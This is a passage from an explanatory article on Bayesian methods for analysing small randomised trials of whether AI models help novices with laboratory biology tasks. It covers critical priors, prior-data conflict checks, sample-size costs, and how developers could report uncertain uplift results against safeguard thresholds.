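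When neither arm has any successes, the exact likelihood for how successes split between the arms is flat, so the skeptical and enthusiastic readers both keep their priors unchanged. Adding half a success to each arm would instead create an estimate close to no effect, with the weight of about one success, even though the data contain no such evidence.

Hong and colleagues met the same problem in their main analysis. They had preregistered a z-test, which relies on a normal approximation, but switched to Fisher's exact test before they learned who had used AI, because there were too few successes. *Sample Size Requirements for Calibrated Approximate Credible Intervals for Proportions* offers a way to plan for this by finding the smallest sample at which an approximate interval closely matches the exact Bayesian one. Because the approximate interval ignores the prior, the prior also has negligible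 influence at that sample size. With smaller samples, analysts should do the exact calculation, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

### Priors that would overturn a result

An analyst using imaginary results keeps the prior fixed and varies the data. The analyst can instead keep the data fixed and find the critical prior, which is the one that would just overturn the conclusion. Readers can then ask whether anyone could reasonably hold that prior.

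Robert Matthews of Aston University developed the best-known version, the Analysis of Credibility. It starts from the limits of a significant 95% confidence interval, L and U, on the log scale. For a skeptical prior centred on no effect, the critical 95% range runs from −S to S, where:

S = (U − L)² / (4√(UL))

Someone with exactly this prior would end up with a 95% credible interval that just touches no effect. Anyone more skeptical would remain unconvinced.

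*Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* applies the formula to RECOVERY, a large trial of steroids for patients in hospital with COVID-19. The odds ratio for death was 0.59, and the critical prior runs from 0.84 to 1.19. To reject the result, a doctor would have to be 95% sure beforehand that steroids lower the odds of death by no more than about 16% and raise them by no more than about 19%. That belief is equivalent to the evidence from an earlier trial that found no difference, with 244 deaths in each arm.

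The laboratory trial's only significant result for a whole task is much weaker. Among people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 40 of 64 without it. The risk ratio is 1.275, with a 95% interval from 1.022 to 1.625. Taking logarithms gives L = 0.0218 and U = 0.4855, so:

S = (0.4855 − 0.0218)² / (4 × √(0.4855 × 0.0218)) = 0.52

The critical prior runs from 0.59 to 1.69 when converted back to risk ratios. A skeptic who held it would be just unconvinced by the result. Because 62.5% of people succeeded without AI, the risk ratio could not have exceeded 1.6 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. The critical prior therefore includes every possible benefit, so even a slightly skeptical reader could doubt the result.

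Odds ratios have no such ceiling. On that scale, the critical prior has the weight of about 4 successes, compared with 11 for the forecasters' skeptical prior. The equivalent figure for Zhang and colleagues' written tasks was about 520. The limits for cell culture are also unstable because the lower end of the confidence interval is so close to no effect. A simpler formula for the interval would move the limits to 0.56 and 1.79.

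For a null result, the relevant critical prior is an enthusiastic one. Suppose a developer wants to conclude from the core sequence that AI probably doesn't double the odds, meaning that the probability of a doubling is below 5%. An enthusiast whose prior came from an anchor of about 1.48, by the usual 5% rule, would barely agree, and one with a higher anchor would not. But the enthusiast who agrees had given a doubling a probability of only 10% before the trial, so the null result reassures only people who already thought a doubling was unlikely.

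Running Bayes's theorem backwards only identifies the belief that a critic would have to defend. Judging whether that belief is reasonable takes outside evidence. Some statisticians nevertheless regard the method as cheating.

### When the data contradict the prior

A prior can also be so far from the data that readers should question one or the other. The statistician George Box proposed a check for this in 1980. It measures how far the observed effect x is from the prior's centre d₀, allowing for the uncertainty in both:

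z = (x − d₀) / √(SD² + SE²)

For the enthusiast and the core sequence:

z = (−0.25 − 1.00) / √(0.61² + 0.69²) = −1.36

A result at least this surprising would occur about 17% of the time if the enthusiast's prior were right and 79% of the time if the skeptic's were. By this check, neither prior clearly conflicts with the trial.

Penn describes several other measures of conflict, which can give different impressions. His "surprise index" divides the distance by the prior's standard deviation alone, which puts the core-sequence result 2.1 standard deviations from the enthusiast's expectation. This sounds more serious than 17% because the index ignores the noise in the data. Penn points out that all of his measures are built from the same distance and spreads, so five reassuring numbers in a report are not independent evidence.

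Finding no conflict means little when data are sparse. In one small trial of steroids for COVID-19, 2 of 7 patients died with the drug and 2 of 12 without it, which suggests harm. The other trials together showed a clear benefit, but because the small trial had only four deaths, *Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* puts the chance of a discrepancy this large at 33%. Similarly, the enthusiast's prior passes Box's check partly because nine successes would be compatible with almost any prior.

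The check also does not detect that the forecasters underestimated how hard the tasks were. Both arms did worse than expected, so much of that error cancels out in the odds ratio.

Zhang and colleagues' result does conflict with the skeptical prior. If that prior were right, an effect at least this far from zero would occur only about 3% of the time. Either the written tasks overstated the effect, or a skeptical prior based on laboratory forecasts was too narrow for written tasks. Box's check can't distinguish between these explanations.

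A conflict with a skeptical prior can count in favour of a finding. Held (2018), in *The Assessment of Intrinsic Credibility and a New Argument for p<0.005*, suggests a test for surprising discoveries with no earlier evidence behind them. The analyst finds the critical skeptical prior and checks whether the data conflict with it. If they do, Held calls the finding intrinsically credible, because rejecting it would require a degree of skepticism that the data already contradict.

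At the 95% level, this requires a two-sided p-value below 0.0056. A reader who has only the confidence interval can divide U by L, its limits on the log scale, and check that the ratio is below 5.8. The ratio is 3.3 for RECOVERY and about 22 for the cell-culture result. Held also gives a formula for the chance that an identical experiment would find an effect in the same direction. That chance is about 93% for the cell-culture result, but the formula assumes a flat prior, so a skeptic would put it lower.

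### What more information costs

Using an outcome that more people achieve is the easiest way to get more information from a study. The table shows roughly how many people a trial would need for the skeptic and the enthusiast to reach similar conclusions.

| Success rate | People needed for a gap of 0.2 | People needed for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9%, as in the core sequence | 790 | 1,800 |
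| 10% | 480 | 1,100 |
| 20% | 270 | 610 |
| 50% | 170 | 390 |

The drawback of an easier outcome is that it is usually further from the harm. Hong and colleagues preregistered an intermediate milestone for each task, such as keeping cells alive through one round of growth instead of three. At every milestone except the one for virus production, more people succeeded with AI than without it. But the milestones came so late in each task that they couldn't be used to distinguish people who made a good start from people who made none.

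An easier outcome also needs its own anchor, and researchers should choose the outcome before they see the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against searching for new outcomes after the original ones show no effect. If researchers have to change a measure during a study, they should report both versions.

Pooling adds information from other tasks or earlier studies. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways of doing this with past clinical trials. The simplest, the power prior, raises the old study's likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, so a power of 0.5 counts the study at half weight. Other methods set the weight partly from the new data, so that an old study counts for less if it disagrees with them.

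Chen and colleagues caution that careless borrowing causes bias and false positives when the old and new data conflict. With AI, the more likely mistake is false reassurance, because if a 2026 model is better than its predecessors, adding the 2025 results will lower its estimated uplift. Methods that automatically adjust how much they borrow need enough new data to detect a conflict, so they are least dependable in small studies, where borrowing would help most.

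Larger trials avoid these problems but are expensive. At the 2025 trial's cost per person, 790 participants would cost nearly $10 million, though the true figure would probably be lower because some costs are fixed. Hong and colleagues also suggest running larger pilots to get a realistic success rate, or giving participants more time. A longer trial should produce more successes, but the models it tests would be older when the results came out.

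Stricter standards of proof require even more participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about what AI causes. Moving from the laboratory trial's one-sided 5% test to a two-sided 0.5% test requires about twice as many people for a 90% chance of detecting the same effect. Testing whether the effect differs between groups, such as biologists and non-biologists, takes roughly four times as many people as testing the main effect.

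Designers could set a target number of successes instead of participants, as cancer trials often do with deaths. They could recruit groups of novices until about 47 people had completed the core sequence, the number needed to cut the gap to 0.2. This would protect the study against misjudging how hard the tasks are, the laboratory trial's main statistical problem. But the budget would be unpredictable, and later groups would have to use either newer models than the earlier groups or outdated ones.

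Another option is to repeat a modest trial. *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success* (2020) proposes a way to judge the second result. The analyst finds a skeptical prior that makes the original finding unconvincing. The replication succeeds if its data fit the original estimate sufficiently better than they fit that skeptical prior. This method would suit the cell-culture result, which was suggestive and easy to doubt, if the second trial used comparable models.

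### What to report when the readers still disagree

Suppose a developer would tighten its safeguards if there were more than a 25% chance that AI multiplies the odds of success by over 1.5. After the laboratory trial, the skeptic puts that chance at 13% and the enthusiast at 54%, so only the enthusiast would tighten the safeguards. The developer should report both probabilities next to the 25% threshold and say that the data don't settle the matter.

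For a reader whose prior is as strong as these two, the probability passes 25%, where the decision changes, if their best guess before the trial was an odds ratio above about 1.44. Every group of forecasters expected a higher odds ratio than that, even the virologists. Someone who rejects tighter safeguards because of this trial therefore needs a reason to have expected less uplift than the forecasters did.

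The developer can then say how much more evidence would resolve the disagreement. At the same success rates, a trial of about 390 people would have brought the enthusiast below 25%. That is half the number needed to cut the gap to 0.2, because the readers only have to agree on the decision. Until such a trial exists, the choice depends on which mistake is worse, and the developer should state which one it has chosen to risk.

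*STREAM (ChemBio)* mainly covers benchmarks and offers only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, but two of its criteria fit this situation well. One is that developers should state what results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. For a null result, the imaginary results show what would have changed the conclusion. A developer that had done the calculation before the laboratory trial would have known that, with five successes in the internet-only arm, no result could have persuaded the enthusiast that AI doesn't help.

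The other criterion is whether the developer reports any notable disagreement about how to interpret the results, and how it dealt with that disagreement. The gap between the skeptic's and the enthusiast's posteriors measures the size of such a disagreement. *STREAM (ChemBio)* illustrates the criterion with an invented case in which three of eight safety staff object to a risk rating, outside experts review their objections, and the company schedules an earlier reassessment.

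Its invented example of registered conditions includes an uplift of at least 30 percentage points among novices. In the laboratory trial, that would have been a success rate of about 37% with AI, or an odds ratio of about 8. Even with only nine successes, the skeptic, the neutral reader and the enthusiast would all dismiss an effect that large. The same data can be too sparse for one threshold and sufficient for another, which is a good reason to choose the threshold first.

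*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting exact p-values and effect sizes with confidence intervals, and setting a threshold for practical importance before the analysis. It also recommends replacing "significant" and "non-significant" with a scale from "suggestive" to "very strong". Its 0.005 standard is close to Held's 0.0056, and the cell-culture result is at most suggestive by either standard.

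A strict p-value threshold guards against false claims of uplift, but it doesn't prevent false reassurance and may encourage it by making null results more common. The guidelines partly address this by suggesting equivalence tests when researchers expect a small effect or none. A safety team should treat those tests as essential. The guidelines are new, and their authors acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies.

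They include a template for stating a result, which names the people, the comparison, the period and the uncertainty. For the core sequence, with the posteriors added, it might read:

Among novices recruited around Boston, eight weeks of access to mid-2025 AI models changed the completion rate by an estimated −1.4 percentage points compared with the internet alone (95% confidence interval, about −9 to 6). The probability that AI at least doubled the odds of completion is 4% under a skeptical prior and 30% under an enthusiastic one. Nine people completed the sequence, too few to bring readers who hold these different priors into agreement. Claims about other models, tasks or groups of people need separate evidence.
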